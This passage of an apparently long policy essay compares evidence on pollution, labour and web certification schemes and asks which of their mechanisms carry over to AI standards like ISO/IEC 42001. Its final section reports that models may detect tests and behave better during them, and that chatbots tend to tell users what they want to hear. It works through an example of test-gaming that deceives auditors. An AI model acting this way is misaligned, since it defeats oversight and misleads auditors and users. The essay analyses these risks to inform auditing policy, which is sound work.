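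Forest managers have also left certification in practice. A 2014 change to the FSC standard required certified forests to keep at least 80 per cent of their intact forest landscape, which is forest still in its natural state. In Russia, concessions with such forest then became less likely to get or keep a certificate than concessions without it. Isman and her co-authors find signs that the change helped conserve intact forest in the concessions that stayed certified. They do not find less tree loss there, so the cause of the improvement remains unclear.

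### Why sellers may prefer inaccurate certificates

Firms can gain from a certifier's mistakes even without bribery. Suppose two makers of good stoves compete for the same customers. If an accurate test certifies both, buyers see no difference between them, and they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. If an inaccurate test fails one of them, the other can charge more. Mistakes can therefore reduce price competition, but they also make the certificate less informative, so buyers will pay a smaller premium for a certified product.

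In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, Shapiro and Vu (2025) show that accurate certification is more profitable for sellers than noisy certification if buyers care only about average quality, because the loss of information then matters more. Noisy certification can be more profitable if buyers are loss-averse, meaning they especially dislike getting less than they expected. Such buyers mark down an uncertified product more heavily, because it might be either good or bad.

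Shapiro and Vu tested the theory on 152 students in Vietnam, who traded in groups of two sellers and two buyers. A computer drew the quality of each seller's product, and the seller could pay for a certificate before setting a price. The inaccurate certificate showed the true quality with a known probability between 50 and 90 per cent, and a random value otherwise.

| Average profit per seller | Accurate certificate | Inaccurate certificate |
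|---|---|---|
| Quality between 50 and 100 | 42.61 | 44.83 |
| Quality between 80 and 100 | 45.82 | 64.06 |

Sellers earned 5 per cent more with inaccurate certificates when quality varied widely and 40 per cent more when it varied little. Buyers earned more with accurate certificates in both cases. Sellers' profits differed partly because sellers bought accurate certificates more often and so paid more in fees. Before fees, accurate certificates were sometimes more profitable for sellers when quality varied widely, but always less profitable when it varied little. The finding that sellers earn more with inaccurate certificates is therefore better supported for products of similar quality.

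The students earned about $2.25 each, and nobody could buy a favourable mistake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real certifiers behave. But it does identify a reason for an industry to tolerate poor certification even if bribery were better policed. An industry that writes its own standard or approves its own certifiers may have little interest in making the test more accurate.

### What made the auditors truthful

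The Gujarat trial changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and whether anyone checked the results, all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. An auditor who is paid well but never checked can pocket the extra money and still take a bribe. If plants choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency win business even when their results are checked. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little cannot afford to take the measurements.

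There is some evidence on the effects of individual features. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, though something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants in the old system if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, apparently because they realised that such checks could happen there too.

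The back-checkers must be honest as well. The engineering colleges were licensed to audit only the most polluting class of plants, so they never competed for the clients of the auditors they checked. Duflo and colleagues warn against trying to save money by checking very rarely and punishing very heavily, because bribing a back-checker becomes easier and more rewarding when an auditor's fate depends on a few samples. The bodies that accredit certifiers must be honest too, but some interviewees in China described certifiers who owned the body that accredited them. In a theoretical model, Isman finds that accreditation bodies should not be profit-maximising companies, and that they can improve welfare only if buyers are sophisticated enough or accreditation is compulsory.

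Truthful auditing in Gujarat was not especially expensive. A proper audit cost about $400 more per plant each year, and back-checks cost another $180. Duflo and colleagues used pollution charges in China and Colombia to value the fall in pollution at roughly $7,275 per plant, but they consider the figures too uncertain to conclude that society gained overall. The researchers raised the money for all the auditors' fees in the trial, but they recommend that plants pay into the central fund in a permanent system.

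A regulator can order plants to pay for audits and accept the auditor it assigns. A voluntary label that nearly doubled the price of an audit and ruled out lenient auditors would risk losing members, as the FSC did in Russia. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the researchers promoted their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which have such powers.

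J-PAL considers it reasonable to expect similar results from versions of these reforms in other audit markets, but the researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Back-checks require something that two people can measure independently. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures, typically ten days apart, so a large difference between their readings was good evidence of a false report. An ISO 9001 auditor judges whether a firm has suitable routines and follows them, and a second auditor could honestly disagree. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore be much harder with management-system standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, than with pollution limits.

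## Studies of harm: do certified firms pollute, injure or deceive less?

Studies of harm are more relevant to safety standards than studies of sales or exports, because the people at risk are often not the buyers who favor certified firms.

### ISO 14001 and national pollution

A firm certified to ISO 14001 chooses its own environmental targets and runs a system for meeting them, but the standard sets no limit on what a factory may emit. By the end of 2009, more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries held the certificate, according to *Signaling environmental stewardship in the shadow of weak governance*.

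In *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Potoski and Prakash test whether countries become cleaner as the certificate spreads. They track sulphur dioxide emissions in 138 countries from 1991 to 2005 and, for 72 of those countries, biochemical oxygen demand, the measure of organic waste in water that the Gujarat trial used. A 1 per cent increase in certification went with a fall of about 0.064 per cent in sulphur dioxide emissions. If the same relationship holds for large changes, doubling the number of certificates would go with a fall of 4.3 per cent (2^(−0.064) = 0.957). They found no significant relationship between certification and water pollution.

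A fall of 4.3 per cent is surprisingly large. If certified factories emit 3 per cent of a country's sulphur dioxide and their number doubles, the newly certified factories would emit about another 3 per cent, assuming they resemble the first group. Even if they all stopped polluting, national emissions could not fall by 4.3 per cent. The estimate makes sense if certification is concentrated among very large emitters, such as smelters and power stations, or if uncertified factories copied the certified ones. Otherwise something else must have reduced emissions in the countries where certification spread, such as a switch from coal to gas.

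A year later, in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, Potoski and Prakash (2014) used data from 159 countries to test whether the effect depends on domestic law. ISO 14001 reduced sulphur dioxide in countries with less stringent environmental regulation but had no effect where regulation was stringent. Because the outcome is harm, b3 is positive, so the certificate is a substitute for regulation.

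The likely reason is that strict laws already require some of the improvements that certification would bring. Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes a year and a cheap filter would remove 40 of them. If the law requires the filter, every factory has one and certification changes nothing. Otherwise, a certified factory may install it and cut its emissions to 60 tonnes. If the strict law requires only the filter, certification has fully replaced the law at that factory. But if the strict law also requires a scrubber that removes another 50 tonnes, an uncertified factory under that law emits 10 tonnes, while the certified factory under the lax law still emits 60. The interaction is positive in both cases.

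If certified firms under lax laws do install the filter, they pay for something their competitors don't. This fits the earlier finding that ISO 14001 lowered the profits of firms in China, India and Pakistan, especially where institutions were weak. The spending that lowers profits may also be what protects the firms' neighbours.

Studies from the United States, where environmental law is comparatively strict, have mixed results. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a conference draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, describe two further studies in which certified facilities cut their emissions more than others, and one in which certification had no link with reductions. They put less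 trust in several older, more favourable surveys because the managers who answered had probably also helped decide whether their firm should join the programme.

These results could be compatible with the cross-country ones, because an effect confined to a few thousand facilities can easily fail to show up in a national total. The American studies also may not have fully removed the selection effect. In *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016) find that the certificate's effect varies by country and by type of environmental impact, and warn that the usual instrumental-variable methods may not adequately correct for selection.

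Potoski and Prakash had predicted that results would differ between air and water pollution. They argue that firms concentrate on what regulators and campaigners notice, and they class sulphur dioxide as a visible pollutant and organic waste in water as a less visible one. In the 2014 study, certification had no association with water pollution under either strict or lax law. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, most of the improvement was in water. The audits there made waste water visible to a regulator that could shut the plant. The type of pollutant may matter less than whether somebody with power over the firm sees a measurement of it.

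### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation suffered, and the share of the public who viewed it favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Its main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt a new programme, Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) uses the programme to test whether peer pressure and shared norms can work without penalties.

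Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes prescribed practices but set no performance targets. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each member assessed itself once a year and sent in the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked it, and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. The association relied on embarrassment instead, and held thousands of meetings a year where members could compare their progress.

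King and Lenox could measure the results because American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They note that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. They used reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

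Members were dirtier than non-members to begin with. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong, as were firms in dirtier branches, larger firms and firms with well-known names. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can say it followed accepted practice. A firm with high emissions has more use for that defence. Membership also makes it harder for outsiders to tell good firms from bad ones.

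Members did not catch up afterwards. Before the programme, they cut their emissions about as fast as other firms. Once it began, other firms' yearly cuts accelerated by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. This difference remained statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for everything constant about each firm. On their other measure, which compares each firm with its own branch of the industry from 1990 on, members also improved more slowly, but this difference lost significance under the same control. The estimate became larger (−0.070, compared with −0.045) but much less precise, because few firms joined or left in those years.

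King and Lenox consider other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. If their emissions were overstated in 1990, they also had less room to improve than it appeared. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and Responsible Care may have contributed by drawing campaigners' attention to firms outside it. King and Lenox therefore claim only that the programme did not make members improve faster than non-members.

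Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise King and Lenox's data and treatment of selection. King and Lenox had to estimate plant size in earlier years from a production ratio that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Firms may also have joined the programme because they found it hard to cut pollution, or because they were going to cut it anyway, and these two reasons would bias the result in opposite directions.

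Gamper-Rabindran and Finger address this problem by using the fact that whole companies join Responsible Care, while individual plants pollute. Suppose local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme then costs Dow less, since it must do some of the work anyway. Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner, the programme is probably the reason. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction in pollution at members' plants between 1988 and 2001, and in some versions of the analysis the plants' air pollution rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to similar plants. In the final published analysis, the rise in toxicity-weighted pollution was about 16 per cent.

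The method assumes that pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana only through membership in Responsible Care. If Dow also used its cleaner New Jersey technology in Louisiana, the method would make the programme look better than it was, so shared technology cannot explain the rise in pollution. If Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the method would make the programme look worse than it was. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

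The result is different for accidents, which membership seems to have reduced, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) uses a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second comparison in the same paper, between members and non-members that had been equally likely to join, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same.

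A code without penalties may prevent accidents but not pollution, because accidents also hurt the firm. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and makes the news, so managers want to prevent one, and a trade association can teach them how. Routine emissions do little harm to the firm and more to its neighbours, so advice alone gives managers little reason to cut them.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* finds that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms in the industry after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. The programme thus benefited chemical firms whether or not members' emissions fell.

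### Adding outside certification

Critics had blamed the lack of independent checks, and the association eventually agreed to add them. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King and Lenox's research had a direct role in the change. From 2005, members had to be certified by accredited outside auditors, who visited their headquarters and some of their plants. Researchers can therefore compare the programme with and without certification.

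*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) follows 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compares the change in members' emissions with the change at other chemical plants. It finds that, on average, certification had no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) makes the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and finds no significant effect on their likelihood or severity. Neither study supports the idea that adding outside auditors was enough to make the programme effective.

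One possible explanation is the design of the audits. According to Vidovic and colleagues, the auditors checked that a company had a management system and was making progress, but did not require it to meet an emissions limit. The audits that cut pollution in Gujarat, by contrast, compared measured emissions with a legal limit. The certified version of Responsible Care was modelled on ISO 14001, so its failure to reduce emissions or accidents is stronger evidence against certifying management systems than against auditing in general.

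The law had also changed. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reports that 87 per cent of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988 but only 25 per cent in 2002. Most of what the auditors checked was therefore already compulsory when they arrived. This explanation is consistent with the cross-country result for sulphur dioxide, where certification added nothing under strict regulation.

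King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body for American reactor operators, and conclude that sanctions by "informed outsiders" may be necessary. The Institute has twice given its assessment of a plant to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considers the Institute highly successful. Among other advantages, the Institute had fewer members than Responsible Care and less competition between them, so its success cannot be credited to the regulator alone.

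### Suppliers' codes of conduct

Many multinationals require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as working hours, pay and safety, and send auditors to check. The workers the code is meant to protect are not party to the contract between the two firms. In *Codes in context* (2015), Toffel, Short and Ouellet made one of the first large comparisons of how well factories in different countries follow such codes. They found that suppliers were more likely to comply in countries with stringent labour law and active participation in the treaties of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. Their earlier working paper, *Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes*, also links compliance to press freedom and the activity of non-governmental organisations.

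*Production Goes Global, Compliance Stays Local* (2015), by Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, using factory audits, interviews and visits to plants in seven countries. A factory's location predicted its compliance better than repeated audits, training or the buyer's power over it did. Factories in China complied much less than factories in countries with stronger regulators and civil society.

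Both studies suggest that codes and domestic institutions are complements, but this does not follow from compliance rates alone. An invented example shows why.

| Violations per factory | No code | Under a code | Removed by the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labour law | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Strong labour law | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Factories under a code have far fewer violations in the country with strong law, 5 compared with 14. Yet the code removes twice as many violations in the country with weak law, so it is a substitute for the law. A researcher who studies only factories under a code sees only the middle column, where the difference between the two countries is

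b2 + b3 = −12 + 3 = −9

This combines the law's own effect (b2) with its influence on the code's effect (b3). To separate them, researchers would also need data on how factories without a code treat their workers.

Hewlett-Packard's audits are more informative on this point because they follow suppliers through the programme. If codes did much where law is weak, repeated audits and training should have brought Chinese factories closer to the rest. But audits and training predicted little, which suggests that the code removed few violations there. This favours complementarity over the pattern in the table.

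Audit errors probably strengthen this conclusion. If auditors are easier to deceive or bribe where institutions are weak, they miss more violations there, and the true gap between countries is larger than the reported one.

*Complements or Substitutes?* (Locke, Rissing and Pal, 2013), which studies the same company's suppliers, finds that private codes and state regulation sometimes reinforced and sometimes replaced each other, depending on the country and the issue. *Beyond the Workplace*, also about Hewlett-Packard, traces many violations to the practices of buyers and their largest suppliers. If a buyer suddenly doubles an order, for example, a factory may be able to deliver only by using illegal overtime. An auditor or inspector who looks only at the factory would not find the cause.

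### Trust seals and security certificates

Websites can deceive visitors about how they use personal data or what a download contains, and visitors usually cannot check. Seals from outside organisations are meant to show which sites can be trusted. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman used independent safety data to compare sites with and without such seals. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The difference persisted among complex commercial sites, so the fact that simple, harmless sites rarely seek a seal does not fully explain it.

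Edelman attributes this to TRUSTe granting seals without much verification. An honest site with a good reputation gains little from a seal, while a dubious one gains a lot if the issuer does not look closely. This resembles the stove market with the lenient auditor, except that good firms now have less reason to apply than bad ones. The seal can do harm without making any site worse, because visitors who rely on it will choose worse sites than those who ignore it.

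Security certification is harder to assess. ISO/IEC 27001 is the management-system standard for protecting information. Researchers can compare data breaches at certified and uncertified firms, but they can count only the breaches that firms discover and disclose. Suppose attackers break into an uncertified firm ten times a year, and it notices and reports four of the breaches. Certification reduces the number of break-ins to eight, but the firm's new monitoring catches six, which it also reports. The firm is now safer but reports 50 per cent more breaches. Firms with valuable data are also more likely to want the certificate and to attract attackers. A simple comparison could therefore make a useful certificate look harmful, much as fuller reporting may have made members of Responsible Care appear to pollute more than they did.

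### Why the results point in different directions

| Standard | Harm | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14001 across countries | Sulphur dioxide | Substitution |
| ISO 14001 across countries | Organic waste in water | Neither: no effect under strict or lax law |
| Responsible Care | Toxic emissions | Complementarity, indirectly: no benefit without penalties |
| Responsible Care | Accidents | Neither: a benefit without penalties, but in one country |
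| Suppliers' codes | Working conditions | Mostly complementarity |
| Trust seals | Unsafe websites | Complementarity, indirectly: unchecked seals attracted bad sites |

Estimating b3 requires comparing a standard's effect under stricter and laxer law, and only the ISO 14001 studies do this. The American studies hold the law roughly constant, and the supplier studies include no factories without a code. The studies therefore disagree partly because they measure different quantities. The one result that clearly favours substitution comes from the ISO 14001 studies, which make the most suitable comparison, but it is based on national totals, where a certificate's own effect is hard to isolate.

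The kind of firm that seeks certification may explain more. *Public authority and private rules* finds that where regulators function well, firms under heavy regulatory pressure are more likely to seek ISO 9001 or ISO 14001 certificates. Pressure from audiences abroad matters more where regulators are weak. Certified firms in badly governed countries would then tend to be exporters whose customers or investors care about their environmental record. The fall in sulphur dioxide under lax laws could therefore be another case in which enforcement came from abroad.

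Firms can also face pressure where enforcement is weak. *What Improves Environmental Compliance?*, by Dasgupta, Hettige and Wheeler, notes that in Mexico, where inspections were sporadic, many plants ignored the rules while others did more than the law required, for non-legal reasons. A certificate can add to such pressure if the people exerting it can see the harm.

Working conditions are harder to monitor from abroad than smoke emissions. An auditor spends perhaps a few days a year in a factory, and managers can prepare for the visit. Workers are there every day, but they can report a violation safely only if the law protects them and someone will investigate or publish what they say. Codes therefore depend on labour inspectors, unions and journalists for much of their information, which would explain why they work better where these groups are strong.

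## What AI standards ask for, and which mechanisms carry over to AI

Like ISO 14001 and the certified version of Responsible Care, ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation manages a risk but does not limit how much harm the organisation may cause. It was published in December 2023, too recently for long-term studies of harm like those of the chemical industry. For now, we can judge it only from its text and from how well the four mechanisms that help certified firms elsewhere apply to AI.

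### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reproduces the international standard unchanged. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so a bank that screens loan applications with a model it bought can seek the same certificate as the company that trained the model.

The firm first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its managers adopt an AI policy that commits the firm to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. The firm then sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the risks to itself, to individuals and to society, and chooses measures, which the standard calls controls, to reduce them. It must also assess how each AI system could affect people, including through foreseeable misuse. It audits itself at planned intervals, and its managers review the results.

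An annex lists 38 controls, including a channel for staff to report concerns, requirements for data quality, logs of what the system does in use, a way for outsiders to report harm, and a plan for telling users about incidents. The accompanying guidance is sometimes specific. For example, it recommends that staff be able to report concerns confidentially or anonymously and that the firm protect them from reprisals. But a firm may leave out a control if it records its reasons.

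The outside auditor checks that the firm has such a system and uses it. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, which the certifier LRQA wrote for its customers, describes a first visit that usually lasts two days. The auditor discusses the firm's business context and strategy with top management, looks at the impact and life cycle of its AI systems, and plans the main audit. ISO/IEC 42001 does not include a test for the auditor to run on a model or a score that a model must reach.

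### How a certified company can release an unsafe model

Suppose a developer has built a chatbot that writes software, and expects some people to ask it for malware. The developer decides the chatbot may comply with at most 5 per cent of malicious requests in testing, but it complies with 12 per cent.

| Clause | What the standard requires | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1 | Set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | Sets the limit at 5% |
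| 6.1.4 | Assess the consequences for people and society, including foreseeable misuse | Records that criminals could use the malware against hospitals |
| A.6.2.4 | Define tests and criteria for their use | Tests the chatbot and records 12% |
| 6.1.3 | Have designated managers accept the remaining risk | Managers accept it because a rival is about to launch |
| A.6.2.5 | Ensure that appropriate requirements are met before deployment | Raises the limit to 15% and releases the chatbot |

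Under the standard's guidance on testing, a developer whose system fails its criteria should reconsider or manage several things, including its performance requirements. The standard also lists the competitive landscape among the circumstances a firm may take into account.

An auditor could object if the developer had skipped the tests or changed the limit without the approval its own procedures require. The auditor might also question a limit so lax that it made every risk acceptable. But no clause sets the limit at 5 per cent or any other figure, and a developer that had chosen 15 per cent from the start would have had less to explain.

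The result would be different if a law prohibited the release of chatbots that complied with more than 5 per cent of malicious requests, because the standard would then complement enforcement. The standard requires the developer's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so managers could not simply raise the limit. The records would also matter more, because a court or regulator could use them to show that managers knew about the danger to hospitals.

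Without such a law, the certificate may still do some good, because somebody at the company had to think about hospitals, and a manager who must personally approve a risk may hesitate. But Responsible Care also prescribed management practices, and they did not make its members cut emissions faster than other firms.

### Rules for the certifiers

In July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that certify firms to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) says the new standard is meant to make audits consistent and credible, since auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a firm manages AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, describes such certification as a new market.

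The final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) bars certifiers from advising their clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out clients' internal audits, even under another name. Certifiers may teach public courses and point out where a client could improve, as long as they don't recommend specific solutions. These rules address certifiers auditing their own work, as some reportedly did in China.

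The draft also allows a certifier to combine several people's expertise, because one auditor may not know enough about both AI and the client's business. Certifiers must have insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. This covers damage that arises when a client breaches its organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001. It is not product liability insurance, so it would not generally compensate a hospital for an attack with the chatbot's malware.

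The Indian accreditation body NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) requires certifiers to analyse conflicts of interest, show how they deal with them and document any remaining risk. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, so the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial removed will almost always remain.

ISO/IEC also notes that a certificate for a firm's management system can form part of a separate scheme for certifying AI products. A product scheme could refuse to certify the 12 per cent chatbot only if somebody had first set a limit and devised a reliable way to test against it.

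### Signalling and contracts

A certificate works as a signal if buyers value the quality it reveals and bad firms find it harder to get than good firms do. Buyers clearly value some qualities of AI, including reliability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. A developer that could prove its system was reliable might win some of them as customers.

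*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers currently have no good way to prove they are careful. Buyers cannot tell careful developers from those that only sound careful, so they discount everyone's claims. Investors have the same problem. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more information may not help, because competitors and plaintiffs can use what a developer discloses about its system's weaknesses against it, a risk that developers can avoid by keeping quiet.

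This is a good argument for some kind of certificate, but a weaker argument for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The developer of the malware-writing chatbot can get certified for about the same cost as a careful developer, since both need the same documents and meetings. The certificate then separates organised firms from disorganised ones, which may interest a buyer but provides little information about the model.

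Buyers must also know which certificate to look for. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) refers to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on or related to AI, and reports that firms are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. Buyers who cannot tell a demanding standard from an easy one have no reason to pay more for a product certified to the demanding one.

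Even a perfectly informative certificate would not address harms that buyers do not bear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of advanced AI into four categories, and buyers have very different reasons to care about each.

| Category of risk | Example | Who mainly suffers | Buyer's reason to pay for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal uses a model for a cyberattack | The victims of the attack | Weak |
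| Unintended behaviour | A model writes faulty code | The customer, sometimes bystanders | Strong for its own losses |
| Information security | A thief steals user data or the model itself | Users, or whoever the thief attacks with the model | Strong for its own data |
| Social effects | A user becomes addicted to AI or harms themselves | Users and their families | Mixed |

The hospital in the earlier example did not buy the chatbot. The chatbot's customers want it to write good software, and some may prefer a version that refuses fewer requests.

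Certification can also make contracts cheaper, but only if the parties can verify the terms. Suppose an accountancy firm buys a system to read invoices, and the contract allows errors on at most 1 per cent of them. The firm can check this by running the system on 2,000 old invoices and counting the errors. A promise that the system will almost never do something dangerous is much harder to check. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would fail 100 times a day at a million uses a day, but it would still pass 30,000 consecutive tests about 5 per cent of the time (0.9999^30,000 = 0.05). To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is lower than that, a customer would need about 30,000 tests that resemble real use, without a single failure.

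A customer can more easily require a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than write its own rules for how the developer manages data and incidents. One of the standard's controls has the developer allocate responsibilities among itself, its suppliers and its customers, which may make it clearer who has to answer for a failure. But the contract still doesn't cover whether the model is safe. White reports a similar complaint in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*. The OECD economist Luis Aranda said that standards describe what good looks like without explaining how to measure it.

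The contracting mechanism also has less to replace in AI than in the cross-country surveys, where certificates seemed most valuable in countries with weak commercial courts. Many leading AI developers are American, and American courts enforce contracts well, so a business customer can already sue over a broken promise. But the United States has no cross-sector federal AI law and lacks a regulator to act for people like the hospital's patients, so the studies of pollution are a better guide to AI than the studies of exports.

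### Better practice and foreign markets

A standard can improve a developer's work if it prescribes practices known to reduce risk. Some of the practices in ISO/IEC 42001, such as logging events and monitoring a system after release, are familiar from other software. They should help against ordinary failures, especially at firms that had never used them.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tested a more detailed kind of assessment on a working system, part of an art installation in which a webcam captures a viewer's face and a film changes according to the emotions detected. They used a catalogue of questions for assessing AI applications from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which has six headings: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

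An earlier assessment had found problems that nobody could fix because the original software was no longer being developed, so Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the model. Its data contained too little information on race, age and other characteristics to assess whether the model worked equally well for everyone. They adapted the datasets, improved the model and assessed it again. The new version was more accurate, more reliable and fairer across demographic groups, and it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

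This is encouraging evidence for the improvement mechanism, but it comes from one small system whose developers also did the assessment. They examined only two of the six headings and, for lack of time, left out others with a similar level of risk. Testing also revealed problems that a review of documents alone could have missed, which is a reason for caution about audits that rely mainly on documents. Passing did not show that the system complied with the European Union's AI Act, because the catalogue predates the final law and the harmonised European standards were not yet complete.

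Emotion recognition is also easier to assess than a general-purpose model. A researcher can label a face as happy, compare the label with the model's answer, and repeat this for different groups. Nobody has an equivalent set of correct answers for everything a chatbot might do. The more unusual the danger, the less developers know about which practices prevent it, so a standard has less knowledge to spread.

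Borrowed enforcement requires a market whose buyers or officials insist on the standard. The European Union is the obvious candidate, but it currently puts little pressure on companies to conform to ISO/IEC 42001. As Autischer and colleagues point out, certification does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act, and European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286, to support that compliance.

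Even if buyers in one market insist on safety, their demands apply only to what developers sell there. If a developer makes its model safer by changing how it trains it, users everywhere benefit, because training a separate model for other markets is expensive. But a filter that blocks dangerous requests is easy to switch on for European users and off for everyone else. Foreign buyers also have little influence over what a developer does with a model it never sells. Brundage and colleagues stress that such a model can still cause harm, and want auditors to examine companies' internal use of AI as well as their products.

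### Why AI is hard to measure

A standard with numerical limits could have stopped the release of the malware-writing chatbot. But a limit is only useful if the measured number still reflects safety once developers have a reason to improve it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "specification overfitting" for cases where a system focuses so heavily on a specified metric that it harms its performance or the broader goal behind the metric.

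Suppose a standard requires chatbots to refuse at least 95 per cent of 1,000 published malicious requests, and a developer trains its chatbot on those requests.

| Invented figures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Published malicious requests refused | 80% | 99% |
| New malicious requests refused | 78% | 79% |
| Harmless security questions refused | 3% | 20% |

The chatbot now meets the standard, but it is hardly safer and has become much less useful to people who defend computers against attack.

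Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 research papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured an additional property of AI systems, such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them, researchers also tried to improve the property, and in 48 they studied how this affected other measures. But 59 contained no advice on how developers should use such measurements, and only one contained a concrete recommendation for improving a system overall. The review is now fairly old, and it doesn't measure how often overfitting happens in practice.

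In a more recent example, Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe commercial chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which improves satisfaction scores but makes answers less reliable. Satisfaction is a commercial target, not a safety standard, but a developer that optimises for a certifier's score faces the same danger. Overfitting isn't inevitable, since the emotion-recognition model improved in both accuracy and fairness, but its developers wanted a better model and had no customer waiting for a certificate.

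The second difficulty is that a model may behave differently when someone tests it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that advanced models are increasingly able to detect tests and adjust their behaviour. They cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for the view that capability tests before release are no longer enough of a safeguard on their own. Their paper advocates certification, and it reports the problem second-hand without estimating its size.

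Even so, the possibility undermines back-checks, one of the best safeguards for auditors. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real conversations but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in them. An honest auditor would measure a rate of 0.2 per cent, and a second auditor who repeated the test would confirm that figure, though it is a tenth of the true rate. Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a boiler's emissions do not depend on who measures them. An AI auditor would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or data from real use, which raises privacy questions and often comes too late to prevent the harm.

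Standards and audits also go out of date quickly. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out actions with little or no human oversight. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, task length would grow eightfold between yearly surveillance audits and 512-fold (nine doublings) over a three-year certification cycle. An auditor who assessed an agent on ten-minute tasks would know little about a successor that can work for more than an hour.

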